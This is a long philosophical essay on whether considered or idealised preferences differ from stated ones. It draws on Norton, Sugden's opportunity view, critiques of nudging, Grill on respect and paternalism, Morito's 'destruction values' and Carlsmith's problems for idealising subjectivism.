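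The last argument comes from a 1977 article by the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who assert that no one can persuade an adult out of a deplorable taste. They propose to treat preferences as fixed and much the same for everyone, so that economists can explain every change in behaviour by prices and incomes. Norton traces this view to emotivism, the theory that value statements express feelings and are not open to rational argument. Emotivism was popular among the logical positivists from the 1930s to the 1950s, and Norton thinks later philosophers have shown that it misses most of what is interesting in moral argument.

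These arguments support principles of very different strength. On the *methodological* version of consumer sovereignty, economists leave preferences unquestioned while they do economics, but others may study and criticise those preferences. On Stigler and Becker's *strong* version, there is little to learn from studying how preferences form and no point in criticising them. Norton accepts the methodological version and rejects the strong one.

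The difference between the strong and methodological versions of consumer sovereignty matters for what the present generation owes to later ones. The economist Robert Solow wrote that what future people will like or want is "none of our business". As Norton reconstructs his reasoning, future people may still love wilderness after we have destroyed it, but we can't be blamed for that because we couldn't have known. Or they may be happy with rainforest theme parks, in which case they have lost nothing they care about. Norton points out that we could also protect wilderness so that people grow up to love it. On the strong version, we would have no reason to consider this. On the methodological version, future preferences are outside an economist's remit, but voters may well have reason to consider them.

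Norton's replies work well against the arguments about method and against emotivism. His reply to the democracy argument is less complete. He shows that a person can want what is bad for him, and that saying so is compatible with democracy. But his friend had asked who should decide. Even if people don't always know what is good for them, someone who thinks the addict is harming himself still has to say whether anybody may act on that opinion.

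### Opportunity without stable preferences

Consumer sovereignty seems to presuppose that consumers have settled preferences. Behavioural economists, who study economic decisions with the methods of psychology, have found that consumers often don't. For example, people who face the same choice twice within a few minutes choose differently about a quarter of the time. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, the economist Robert Sugden (2005) accepts this evidence but still defends consumer sovereignty.

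Sugden takes a contractarian approach. He looks for proposals that each citizen can value from his or her own point of view, rather than telling a benevolent planner what is best for society as a whole. He therefore needs an account of what a typical citizen values. The usual candidate is the person's preferences, provided they are coherent and stay the same under experience and reflection. Sugden calls such preferences "considered", but he requires much less than Norton does, since the person doesn't need a world view or any information beyond what she already has.

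Even these modest conditions can fail. In one of Sugden's examples, Jane strongly prefers pasta for dinner when asked at ten in the morning, and chicken when asked at half past. Unless something explains why the value of her dinner should depend on when she is asked, it is hard to say that either preference expresses what she values. Some economists think that people like Jane have an underlying preference that they would discover with enough practice. Sugden says the evidence is mixed, since some inconsistencies fade with experience and others persist. He asks what welfare economics could be like if the underlying preferences turned out not to exist.

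Sugden answers with an example in which he goes into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and sees a cabinet of chilled cans. He is thirsty, but the drinks are all sweet and he usually dislikes sweet drinks. After some hesitation he buys one. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would have left without one, so his preference for the drink is neither stable nor considered. But he values being able to buy it, and that judgement is considered, because he still holds it after reflection. He values the opportunity to satisfy his desires as he experiences them, however arbitrary they are.

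A critic might say that merely wanting something is no reason to get it. Sugden replies that a contractarian shouldn't demand such reasons from the people he addresses. The contractarian need only ask whether it is psychologically credible that people value opportunities to get what they want, and whether he can describe what they value without contradicting himself.

He tests the second point on a man called Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 today and sell it back for £9 tomorrow. The ticket is worth more than £11 to Joe when he is unhappy, because he then likes risks, and less than £9 when he is happy. He is equally likely to be happy or unhappy each day. If he is unhappy today and happy tomorrow, he will buy the ticket, sell it back and lose £2. Joe might seem better off if someone stopped him from buying or from selling.

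Most ways of analysing the problem support this. Sugden assigns a value of 0 to not buying the ticket and −1 to buying it and selling it back, by Joe's preferences in either mood. Buying and keeping it is worth 2 by unhappy Joe's preferences and −2 by happy Joe's. If Joe is unhappy today, the expected values are as follows.

| Joe's options | By unhappy Joe's preferences | By happy Joe's preferences | Equal-weight average |
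|---|---|---|---|
| He may buy, and may sell back | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| He may buy, but not sell back | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| He may not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each mood, Joe would like to restrain what he does in the other, and no way of weighting the two moods' preferences ranks full freedom highest. Meta-preferences don't help either, because if Joe identifies with one mood, he will want to prevent what he does in the other.

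Sugden thinks it is a mistake to look for a Joe who stands apart from his moods and has a ranking of his own. The continuing Joe is whoever Joe is at each moment. He bought the ticket when he wanted to buy it and later sold it when he wanted to sell it. Looking back, he can admit that he lost £2 and still regard both the purchase and the sale as his own free choices.

To make this precise, Sugden compares menus of options. One menu is at least as good as another if, for every option on the second, the first has an option that is at least as good by every preference Joe might come to have. A bare offer to lose £2 adds nothing to a menu on which Joe can keep his money, because he wouldn't want to accept it in either mood. But once he has the ticket, being able to sell it back adds something, because when he is happy he would rather sell it than keep it. Being able to buy the ticket adds something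 in the same way. So the menu with both freedoms is the best of the three, even though Joe may use them to lose money.

The rule is coherent, but it never treats an extra option as making a menu worse. Sugden notes that the continuing Joe therefore gains nothing from being able to restrict his own future choices, which is hard to accept for anyone who has asked a friend to hide their cigarettes. Sugden accordingly sets aside cases in which people disavow a preference, and suggests treating a disavowed impulse as if it belonged to another person. For example, someone who enjoys drinking in moderation might support laws that keep drunk people from making decisions with serious long-term consequences. The suggestion would also cover an addict who is trying to quit.

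However, someone has to determine which impulses a person disavows. An addict may disown a craving in the morning and defend it at night. If the morning judgement counts because it is more reflective, then Sugden relies on considered judgement here too, as he already does in claiming that people value opportunity on reflection. He still doesn't need anything close to a complete, coherent ranking of everything a person might choose. Christian Schubert raises a related objection, that people may want to limit their future options to develop themselves. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden replies that his view leaves room for self-development and that people want such limits less often than Schubert suggests. He may be right about shoppers, but how often people want to be restrained is an empirical question, and the answer may be different for gambling.

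*Taking psychology seriously* welcomes Sugden's proposal but calls it insufficient, because people need certain capabilities as well as options to feel in control of what they do. Sugden himself claims only that competitive markets are good at providing the freedom he values for private goods, and for people who own something that others want to buy. His claim covers canned drinks but not the rare orchids on the hillside, because a walker who picks them takes away the next walker's opportunity to see them.

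### The rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists accept the same evidence as Sugden but draw a different conclusion. When irrelevant features of a situation change what someone chooses, they treat at least some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this purifying preferences. The best-known version is in *Nudge* (2008), in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend presenting options in ways that steer people towards better choices without removing the worse ones. They say that such nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". But they also argue that people make many bad decisions that they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Their standard therefore involves idealised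 preferences, although its wording suggests actual ones.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, test this standard on Thaler and Sunstein's own example, a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. One customer, Joe, takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Infante and colleagues imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, and he has the self-control to walk past it. They ask whether the position of the cake would still affect his choice.

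Infante and colleagues think that the position of the food could affect even SuperReasoner's choice. If the facts and Joe's values don't settle whether cake or fruit is better for him, reasoning won't either. SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is in front, and he can take it without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. If full rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a preference, and it would make little sense to say that Joe had had it all along.

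On this diagnosis, economists who purify preferences write as if each human being were a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They use psychology to explain people's mistakes but give no psychological account of the agent who would make none. Infante and colleagues argue against identifying this agent with the slow, reflective thinking that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Reflective thinking, they say, evolved later and mainly supports automatic thinking, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

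Hausman objects that one can often identify what matters to a person without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that is evidence that fruit would serve him better than cake. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that Joe also cares about small pleasures and about being spontaneous now and then. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had brought too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit in the cafeteria. To say that the Joe in front of the mirror is the real one, someone would need an account of correct reasoning that shows the Joe in the cafeteria reasons badly. Asking Joe which of them is his true self may not help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

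This argument counts against treating a single regret as evidence. It is less convincing if Joe regrets the cake in almost every setting except at the counter, and regrets it most when he has had time to think. It also raises a problem for Sugden's own exception, because if people's views of their true selves change with the setting, their views about which impulses they disavow may change too.

*Nudge*'s critics may also be wrong about what purification requires. According to *The Econ within or the Econ above*, we can explain it in terms of structural rationality, or whether a person's attitudes fit together, without assuming an inner agent who follows a perfect reasoning procedure. This would remove the dubious psychology, but as with the stamp collector, coherence alone doesn't show which preference the person should keep.

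Thaler and Sunstein's standard does work in some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that energy customers who pick the more expensive of two tariffs for the same supply are making a mistake, since it is safe to assume they would rather pay less. They also concede that a model with "cold" and "hot" modes of decision may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. In both cases, the choice can be judged by something other than the planner's opinion, either the price or the user's own efforts to stop. The cafeteria has no such measure if Joe's judgement varies with the display.

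Thaler and Sunstein reply, reasonably, that the director has to put something at the front of the counter. If the display creates the customers' preferences, telling her to respect what they want doesn't help, because they have no earlier preferences for her to defer to. The opportunity view doesn't help either, since both displays offer the same cake and fruit. She might have good reason to put the fruit first because it is healthier. But she would then be relying on her own judgement of what is good for her customers, and it would be more honest to say so than to attribute that judgement to them.

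Professionals who act for others sometimes face a similar difficulty. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, with only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments as a guide. One proposal is to correct the answers with a statistical model until they fit the standard theory of rational choice. Infante and colleagues don't object to tidying the data this way so that the doctor can reach a decision, but they do object to the claim that the tidied preferences were in the patient's mind all along.

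### Respect and paternalism

Even if purified preferences existed, it would not follow that others may act on them against a person's will. Interfering with someone for her own good is paternalism. Parents do this openly when they limit a two-year-old's chocolate, and Infante and colleagues point out that the child's wish for chocolate is not a mistake, because she really would enjoy it. A planner who claims to be correcting an adult's mistake seems less paternalistic. But he acts in the name of an informed self who has never existed and so cannot object if he misreports its wishes, while the actual adult he overrides often does object. Thoma (2020) counts humility about other people's interests among the liberal merits of orthodox welfare economics. By the argument from respect, anyone who claims to know what another person would want on reflection should show similar humility.

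Plain factual mistakes are the obvious difficulty for this argument. In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks an official may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. If this is right, one can respect a person by stopping him from doing what he is trying to do.

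Grill, in *Respect for what?*, thinks that Mill reaches his conclusion too quickly. Grill distinguishes respect for a person's will from care for her well-being. To respect a choice or a preference is to believe that one has some reason to let it take effect. He argues that people owe this respect to both choices and preferences, so there is a moral reason not to stop the man even when stopping him is clearly right.

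Grill uses two examples to separate the reasons for respecting choices from the reasons for respecting preferences. Suppose you can't decide between two identical hummus wraps and pick the one on the left. If a colleague swapped it for the other, this wouldn't harm you or frustrate any preference you have between the wraps, but it would still be disrespectful. So choices matter apart from preferences. Now suppose you must lend a jacket to a hiker who always prefers trendy jackets to windproof ones. She doesn't think the choice is hers, and the windproof jacket would be better for her. Grill thinks you still have some reason to lend her the trendy one, so preferences matter apart from choices and well-being.

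Sugden has argued that most people identify with the self that acts and not with the self that makes plans. Grill replies that whatever does the identifying must be a self that reflects. Sugden could accept this, since he already presents the value of opportunity as a considered judgement. He would find it harder to explain why a reflecting self that knows many of its choices rest on mistakes would endorse all those choices and ignore its other preferences.

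Grill's account also lets the official justify stopping the man at the bridge by preferences the man already has, without asking what he would want if he knew everything. The man wants to cross, but he also wants not to fall into the river, and he has many other preferences that he can satisfy only if he survives. Grill would weigh all of these by their intensity, measured by what the man would give up to satisfy them. The other preferences together almost certainly outweigh his wish to cross.

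This doesn't always work. Grill imagines a desperate man who believes that crossing is the only way to save his family from ruin, when in fact he can't save them even if he gets across. He wants to save them more than he wants to live, so his actual preferences favour letting him risk his life for nothing. To deal with this case, Grill gives extra weight to what he calls *true preferences*. These are the relevant actual preferences that remain after removing as few and as weak ones as possible, until the world could satisfy all the rest together. Oedipus, for example, prefers marrying Jocasta to marrying any other woman, and prefers marrying any other woman to marrying his mother. Since Jocasta *is* his mother, one of these preferences must be removed. The desperate man's wish to save his family must be removed because nothing could satisfy it, and his wish to live then counts in favour of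 stopping him.

Unlike the procedures of Brandt and Railton, this one never adds a preference that the person doesn't have. It can also leave false beliefs uncorrected. Someone who prefers to stay indoors because they wrongly believe there is a storm can have that preference satisfied, so it may count as true. Grill holds that a strong balance of actual preferences can outweigh a weak balance of true ones, and he doubts that there is a principled way to fix the weights.

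Addiction is easier to describe on this view than on a view that respects only choices. Grill takes a preference to be an all-things-considered evaluation, so Harsanyi's addict chooses against his preference when he gives in. A friend who hides the drugs respects his preference but interferes with his choice. If another addict has thought about it and wants to carry on, his choice matches his preference, and the friend has to justify hiding the drugs by concern for his well-being or by a stronger preference that the drugs will frustrate. Knowing that someone is an addict is therefore not enough to determine what respect for him requires.

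Grill's hardest example is an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion. If she has signed a form refusing transfusions, she has made a choice, and her actual preferences probably agree with it. But many Witnesses also hope to live forever in a paradise on earth. Grill thinks this hope can't be satisfied and so isn't a true preference. Without it, the patient's preference against the transfusion may be weaker than her preference for recovery. He concludes that doctors have *some* reason to give her the blood against her choice, although he thinks respect for what she actually chose and prefers will often outweigh it. To find that reason, a doctor must decide that the patient's religion is false. Opponents of paternalism will say that doctors shouldn't make that kind of decision for their patients.

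## Whether considered preferences reduce to stated ones

Grill's doctors would be acting on preferences that their patient never put into words and would probably disown if she woke up. Norton's considered preferences are even further from anything a person has said, because they belong to someone who has worked out a complete world view. A sceptic may suspect that claims about such preferences rest only on what somebody says people want. If so, considered preferences could not correct stated preferences, because they would just be more statements about what people want.

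### The argument from evidence

Norton admits that nobody has ever finished the deliberation that he describes. A sceptic can build an argument on that admission.

1. Nobody has completed the deliberation that defines a considered preference.
2. So anyone who acts on a person's considered preference must rely on what that person, or someone speaking for them, says it would be.
3. A preference that someone reports in words is a stated preference.
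4. So anyone who acts on considered preferences is really acting on stated ones.
5. So considered preferences are nothing more than a kind of stated preference.

Decision-makers do not always have to rely on what someone says. When Ron asks for medicine B, his doctor can infer from a laboratory result and his evident wish to get well that he would prefer A if he knew the facts about his pneumonia, even though nobody has expressed a preference for A.

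Ron's doctor does have to assume something, however. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observers can't learn both an agent's preferences and how rational the agent is from behaviour alone, and have to add normative assumptions. For example, a man who keeps losing at cards to his nephew may want to win and play badly, or he may play well and want the boy to win. The scores fit both explanations. Similarly, the doctor can safely assume that Ron wants to recover and knows little about drugs, rather than that he knows a lot about drugs and wants to stay ill. So the sceptic can say that anyone who acts on a considered preference relies on somebody's judgement, even if nobody has made a statement.

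The argument also conflates two kinds of statement. When Ron says "I want B", he expresses a preference. When his doctor says "he would want A if he knew", she makes a prediction about him, which may be false and need not match what she wants herself. A niece can sincerely say that her late uncle would have wanted to keep the farm even if she hopes the family sells it. The sceptic has shown only that people who act on considered preferences rely on beliefs about them, as they do with most things they act on.

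The last step, from what decision-makers rely on to what considered preferences are, confuses a fact with the evidence for it. A fisheries office may have only estimates of how many fish live in a large lake, but the number of fish is not an estimate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difference in *On the limits of idealized values* with an imaginary robot programmed with the goal of maximising paperclips. Observers can learn the goal from the robot's behaviour, but it is the robot's goal because it is in the program.

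If the argument worked, it would also rule out the preferences people actually have, since nobody observes those directly either. The warden knows what the walker wants only from what she tells him and what she does, but she can still lie to him about the orchid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether economists mean a mental state by "preferences" or a separate theoretical concept. Someone who denies that any preferences are mental states might accept the sceptic's conclusion more readily, but their objection would then apply to all preferences, not just considered ones.

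People who speak for others sometimes discover that they were wrong. *Value, Metaphysics, and Anthropocentrism* (Morito 1995) describes foresters who used clear-cutting to maximise revenue, believing that this would bring logging communities stability and well-being. They overlooked the forests' spiritual, cultural and recreational importance to people, and the communities ended up dissatisfied and insecure. The paper also describes animal rights activists in Ontario who supported Native values and later found that these did not match the value they placed on wildlife. Neither group could have been mistaken if saying what people valued had been enough to make it so.

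However, the foresters discovered their mistake because actual people were discontented. Nobody will meet the person who has completed Norton's deliberation, so no similar discovery could correct a claim about what that person wants. The comparison with the lake may also be too generous. Asking what someone would want under a perfected world view may be more like asking how many fish the lake would have if it were perfect than how many it has now. Nobody can estimate the number in a perfect lake until someone says what a perfect lake is.

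### The argument from social opinion

Norton holds that a rationally adopted world view perfects a person's wants. According to Morito, Daniel Holbrook charged in a 1990 article that environmentalists judge philosophical theories by how well those theories support the aims of environmentalism, and that they are "more confident of the particulars than they are of a theory". His example was Norton's 1984 paper, which counts people as environmentalists if they condemn things like the careless storage of toxic waste or the wanton extermination of species, and then looks for principles to support those condemnations. Considered preferences are central to these principles, and Morito writes that these preferences are "nevertheless determined relative to social opinion".

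One can spell out the charge as follows.

1. A preference counts as considered only if it fits a rationally adopted world view, which includes moral and aesthetic ideals.
2. Which world views count as rationally adopted depends on the opinions of some society or group.
3. A group's opinions consist of what its members say they approve of and condemn.
4. So whether a preference counts as considered depends on what people say they approve of and condemn.

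This conclusion would be more awkward for Norton than that of the argument from evidence, because the statements that matter would not even have to be the person's own. A majority could then decide what she would prefer on reflection.

But Holbrook's evidence concerns how Norton arrived at his theory, and the argument needs a claim about what makes a world view rational. Philosophers often start from judgements they are sure of and look for principles that fit. Most people are surer that it is wrong to torture someone for fun than of any theory that explains why. The method becomes suspect if nothing could lead its users to give up their initial judgements. Morito thinks this is true of many environmentalists, because people at the professional meetings he attended at best tolerated theoretical questions unless the answers supported their existing views. That is a fair criticism of those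 people, but it doesn't show that Norton's definition has the same fault.

Norton's definition requires a person's scientific beliefs to be well founded, and public opinion can't make them so. Suppose everyone around a lake says that septic tanks do no harm, when in fact the tanks feed algae. A desire for a lakeside cabin that depends on this opinion still fails Norton's test.

Social influences can still affect which facts people take into account. Morito mentions an experiment, described by the landscape architect Michael Hough, in which members of four professions drew the same waterway. An engineer drew the features that mattered for drainage and erosion, and a biologist drew habitats. A landscape architect drew what the place could look like after landscaping, and a technician made the drawing closest to a photograph. They could have drawn such different things without believing anything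 false, but they would probably give different advice about the waterway. Someone who had seen all four drawings could correct for what each one left out.

Ideals are harder to defend against Holbrook's charge. Norton imagines people choosing to live by an ideal for rational or religious reasons. If religious reasons are enough, a community's faith can supply the ideal, and something close to the charge is true in those cases. If an ideal needs rational support, Norton has to explain what kind of support would be more than widespread approval.

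Morito illustrates the difficulty with what he calls "destruction values". He is responding to the environmental philosopher Eugene Hargrove, who wants to protect natural beauty on the same basis as works of art. Many people couldn't explain why the *Mona Lisa* is a great painting, but they accept the judgement of experts because they think the experts represent values they share. Hargrove thinks Western culture also has a tradition of valuing natural beauty, and that people will want to preserve nature once someone makes this value clear to them. Morito replies that the same culture has an equally old tradition of admiring the power to destroy. It survives in monster truck shows and in the legend of Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack whom people admire for levelling forests. Operators of earth-moving machines, he says, often describe flattening a grove as an aesthetic experience that they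 value for itself, apart from the money. Any appeal to tradition that justifies protecting the grove would therefore also justify flattening it.

Morito extends the objection to any attempt to base environmental values on human preferences. The objection can be applied to Norton through the example of a bulldozer driver whose ideal is human mastery over nature. The driver knows what lives in the grove, his beliefs are consistent, and he wants to flatten the grove. This preference fits his world view, so Norton can reject it only by showing that the driver does not hold his ideal rationally. If Norton could say only that most people disapprove of the ideal, Holbrook would be right.

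Morito's objection is a serious problem for an environmentalist, but it doesn't reduce considered preferences to stated ones. Suppose a second driver shares the ideal of mastery but is fond of one old oak and says he wants to spare it. By the standard of his own world view, he should give up this want. So what he says he wants differs from what he would want on consideration, even though both drivers belong to a society that admires destruction. The objection does show that Norton's theory may endorse wants that environmentalists deplore. To rule those wants out, environmentalists may need a standard of value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

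Morito's own alternative faces a similar difficulty. He argues that people do not simply confer value on their surroundings, because human values developed through long interaction with the environment. But he also says that destruction values evolved in the same way, so this history alone is no reason to protect the grove. He argues more convincingly that, because we don't fully understand what our values depend on, we have reason to preserve the environment in which they developed. That reason also applies to people who don't care about nature. But this argument appeals to things the driver already wants, and Norton could use it as well.

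### The argument from the choice of procedure

The bulldozer driver has his own ideal, whatever his society thinks of it. But a person's ideals and wants can conflict, and the person can resolve the conflict differently depending on how they think it through. Carlsmith examines this problem for a view he calls "idealizing subjectivism". On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if, only if *and because* the person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealisation procedure. The word "because" excludes theories on which ideal thinkers only discover what was already valuable.

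It also makes the procedure hard to choose. If we want to know who is best at telling the time, we can check people's answers against a clock. An idealising subjectivist has no independent standard to check against, because the result of the procedure *is* the standard. Nor can we require the procedure to leave a person's values unchanged. We could easily require this for the paperclip robot, because we can read its goal in its program. But people have a jumble of wants, beliefs and habits, and on this view their values are whatever the procedure produces.

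A sceptic can turn the problem into an argument for reduction.

1. A person's considered preferences are the results of an idealisation procedure, and different procedures can have different results.
2. If one procedure is the right one for her, then something independent of her attitudes, or her actual attitudes, or her idealised attitudes must make it so.
3. Nothing independent of her attitudes picks out one procedure.
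4. Her idealised attitudes can't pick one out, because what they are depends on which procedure we use.
5. So her actual attitudes must pick it out.
6. We learn about her actual attitudes from what she says, so her considered preferences reduce to stated ones.

Carlsmith describes the three options and finds problems with all of them. He doesn't conclude that considered preferences are stated preferences, and some of his points count against that conclusion.

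### Procedures fixed without reference to the person's attitudes

Carlsmith finds giving the person full information the most compelling candidate. When he wonders whether something strange is good, he is tempted to ask how he would feel about it if he really understood it, and that question seems to have an answer. Information plainly helps when a person is wrong about how to get what they want, as Ron was.

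Many of the cases philosophers use to recommend idealisation are different. In one of Carlsmith's, Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't want this. She could know everything about herself and her co-worker and still have both wishes, so information doesn't settle which one to give up.

Someone might reply that a fully informed person has learned everything the world can teach her, and the rest is up to her. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this view. But the person must still resolve her conflicts with the same mixture of wants that produced them. Requiring full information also imposes the truth on people who don't care for it. If someone has deliberately arranged her life to keep a comforting illusion, an idealisation that starts by removing it overrules her choice.

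Even if one person could absorb all the relevant information, it is also unclear what that person would be like. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something humans have no concept of. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe can create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a mistake "of truly ridiculous severity".

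Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced him. But he doesn't know whether that process would let him see something precious or turn him into an alien. Carlsmith compares this with asking what a dog would value if it had full information. Someone deciding whether to put down their dog Fido would hardly consult a galaxy-brained being that used to be Fido. People, unlike dogs, can reflect on their own wants, so galaxy Joe arguably continues something Joe has already begun. But Joe can't tell from this whether this particular continuation is a good one.

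The same doubt arises about much smaller changes. Carlsmith describes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too thinks it would brainwash her, but if she reads it, she will think it showed her a better way to live. In a similar case, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to regard time in it as the highest good. They may have discovered how good these experiences are, or they may have become addicted in a way they now endorse.

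A simple test is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content. This rules out an orator who can convince people of anything, but it also rules out attachment to a hometown, since people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and hardly anyone calls that brainwashing. The novel passes the test because it persuades people by what it says. Franklin and colleagues report a different test from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal influence because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the resulting preferences. The novel passes this test too, because the altruist who reads it would understand why she had changed. To disqualify the novel, someone would have to say either that egoism is a bad way to end up, which appeals to a value that the procedure was meant to supply, or that the altruist's present values should decide what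 she reads, which appeals to her actual attitudes.

More detailed procedures bring in more value judgements. Many philosophers recommend *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. But someone has to decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. Carlsmith considers borrowing whatever standards work in fields where we can check the answers, such as physics and mathematics. On this approach, if simple theories tend to be true in physics, we should favour simple principles in ethics. Carlsmith asks why we should, if there is no independent ethical truth that favouring simplicity could help us find.

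So the sceptic seems right that nothing outside a person's attitudes picks out one complete procedure, at least if no values are independent of attitudes. But that doesn't make every part of a procedure equally arbitrary. Correcting Ron's belief about medicine B is an improvement by the standard of his own wish to recover.

### Procedures fixed by the person's actual attitudes

Franklin and colleagues argue that idealisation depends on what people prefer. Idealised preferences are usually the ones a person would have with full information, rational reflection, no pressure and enough time, but they argue that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and the paper cites evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. The wish to have consistent preferences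 is also a preference.

A person can describe a procedure for forming considered preferences without wanting anyone to use it, so the procedure itself need not depend on a preference. Its authority, meaning the reason its results should count for a particular person, plausibly does. It then matters whose preference gives it that authority. If Brandt trusts calm reflection and applies his method to a woman who trusts her feelings, the method has his approval but not hers. If only her own meta-preferences can give a procedure authority, then her actual attitudes choose the procedure.

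If the person chooses how to make up her mind, she may be torn about which method to use. Carlsmith compares resolving this with an idealisation procedure to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them by the best rule. Her choice might also depend on something arbitrary, such as the weather or what she had for breakfast.

It is also unclear why meta-preferences should prevail over other preferences. Harriet's wish not to be sadistic is about another of her wishes, but that alone doesn't explain why it should take priority. Franklin and colleagues concede part of this when they say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order preference. But the two must then be weighed somehow, and relying on another meta-preference to weigh them would raise the same question.

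People can be wrong about how they ought to deliberate. A woman might find out that the method of reflection she trusts would lead her to stop caring about her friends, and she could reasonably doubt the method for that reason. If her present approval were enough to make the method right, she would have no grounds for doubting it. Some people would also approve of methods that would keep them ignorant for life.

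The sceptic settled on actual attitudes by ruling out the other two options, which works only if one of the three must succeed. If a person's actual attitudes don't pick out a single procedure either, she may have no unique set of considered preferences. That would be a problem for Norton, but it would not show that the person's considered preferences are what she says she wants.

### Procedures approved by the selves they produce

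When someone approves of a method that would keep them ignorant, a natural objection is that they wouldn't approve of it if they were better informed. But this objection is circular, because it appeals to their idealised attitudes. One might avoid the circularity by accepting any procedure that the person would approve of *after* going through it. A small example shows why this isn't enough.

Ruth has inherited a meadow and doesn't know what to do with it. She could spend a year walking there alone, reading surveys of its plants and setting aside what other people expect of her. Or she could spend the year working with the neighbours who cut hay there, discussing the same surveys with them and noticing how she comes to feel in their company. She would learn the same facts either way. A gravel company has also offered her a free course of hypnosis. Suppose the three options would have the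 following results.

| Procedure | What Ruth would then want | What she would then think of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| A year alone | To let the meadow grow back into woodland | It was right, because other people's company clouds her judgement |
| A year with the neighbours | To keep it as a hay meadow | It was right, because nobody can judge a shared place alone |
| Hypnosis | To sell it for a gravel pit | It was right, because it cured her of sentimentality |

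Suppose something is good for Ruth if she would want it after a procedure she would then approve of. All three procedures meet this condition, so woodland, hay and gravel are all good for her, but her one meadow can't be all three. Asking the three Ruths to choose between the procedures doesn't help, because each would choose her own. Carlsmith sums up the problem by saying that "self-ratification is too cheap". If he can brainwash someone into caring only about paperclips, he can probably also get them to regard the brainwashing as a revelation.

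Any further check on each procedure would itself need checking. Carlsmith imagines defining value by what he would want if ten copies of him thought for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He can't see why he should stop at ten copies or a thousand years. This is a problem for someone who says that the result of the procedure *constitutes* what is valuable, because any mistake the procedure left in would become part of the definition. A person who only wants advice can settle for an adviser who is better than she is.

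Ruth already objects to letting a gravel company hypnotise her, which gives her a reason to dismiss the third row of the table. But she has no settled view about whether to think alone or in company, so her actual attitudes don't settle the choice between woodland and hay.

### From actual attitudes to stated preferences

Even if the sceptic were right that a person's actual attitudes always pick out one procedure, her considered preferences still wouldn't be stated preferences, because she can have an attitude without putting it into words. Ruth may never have told anyone that she distrusts hypnosis. If the company's representative is charming, she might even tell him that she has every confidence in it. That stated preference about procedures would misreport her attitude.

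The work of Franklin and colleagues supports this reply. They define preferences broadly enough to include unconscious and automatic processes that lead people to like or dislike things. They also note that people may not state their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. So when they say that idealised preferences depend on meta-preferences, they can't mean that idealised preferences depend only on what people say.

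Something can also depend on an attitude without being that attitude. The result of a chess game depends on the players' agreement to follow certain rules, but they can't tell from that agreement who will win. If Ruth decides to spend the year alone, the year has authority because she chose it, but she may be surprised by what she wants at the end of it.

Carlsmith instead thinks that people are free to decide how much authority their hypothetical selves have. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend could simply reject that self's values. He compares this view to existentialism, because people partly create their values by choosing, and he admits that he has no worked-out account of how such choices differ from arbitrary ones. On this view, actual people have the final say, but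 they exercise it by making a decision rather than by reporting a preference they already had.

One can still ask why the friend should reject his Voldemort self. If the reason is that he cares about other people now, his present values take priority over his idealised ones. If he doesn't need a reason, it is hard to see how he could choose badly. Either way, idealisation does not have the authority that a theory like Brandt's gives it, and considered preferences serve only as advice that he may reject.

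### Considered preferences in a theory of value

A definition of value in terms of considered preferences can be correct even if the lack of direct evidence about them means that nobody can apply it with certainty. The choice of procedure is a more serious problem, because a definition that gives three incompatible answers about a meadow's value has to be changed.

Its defenders may hope that all reasonable procedures would eventually lead to the same preferences. Carlsmith grants that they might, and that this would be convenient. Whether they would is partly an empirical question, and in Ruth's case we have supposed that they wouldn't.

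The defenders can also let the theory leave some questions open, as they can when informed versions of one person would recommend different lives. Carlsmith expects that his possible idealised selves would disagree about a great deal, but he doubts that many would devote their lives to eating bricks. So it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if nothing settles what he should do instead. In Ruth's case, the theory could say that X is better for her than Y if she would prefer X to Y after every procedure that her actual attitudes don't rule out. If the procedures disagree, neither is better. If she would prefer both woodland and hay to a gravel pit after either a year alone or a year with her neighbours, then both are better for her than the gravel pit, but the theory doesn't settle whether woodland is better than hay.

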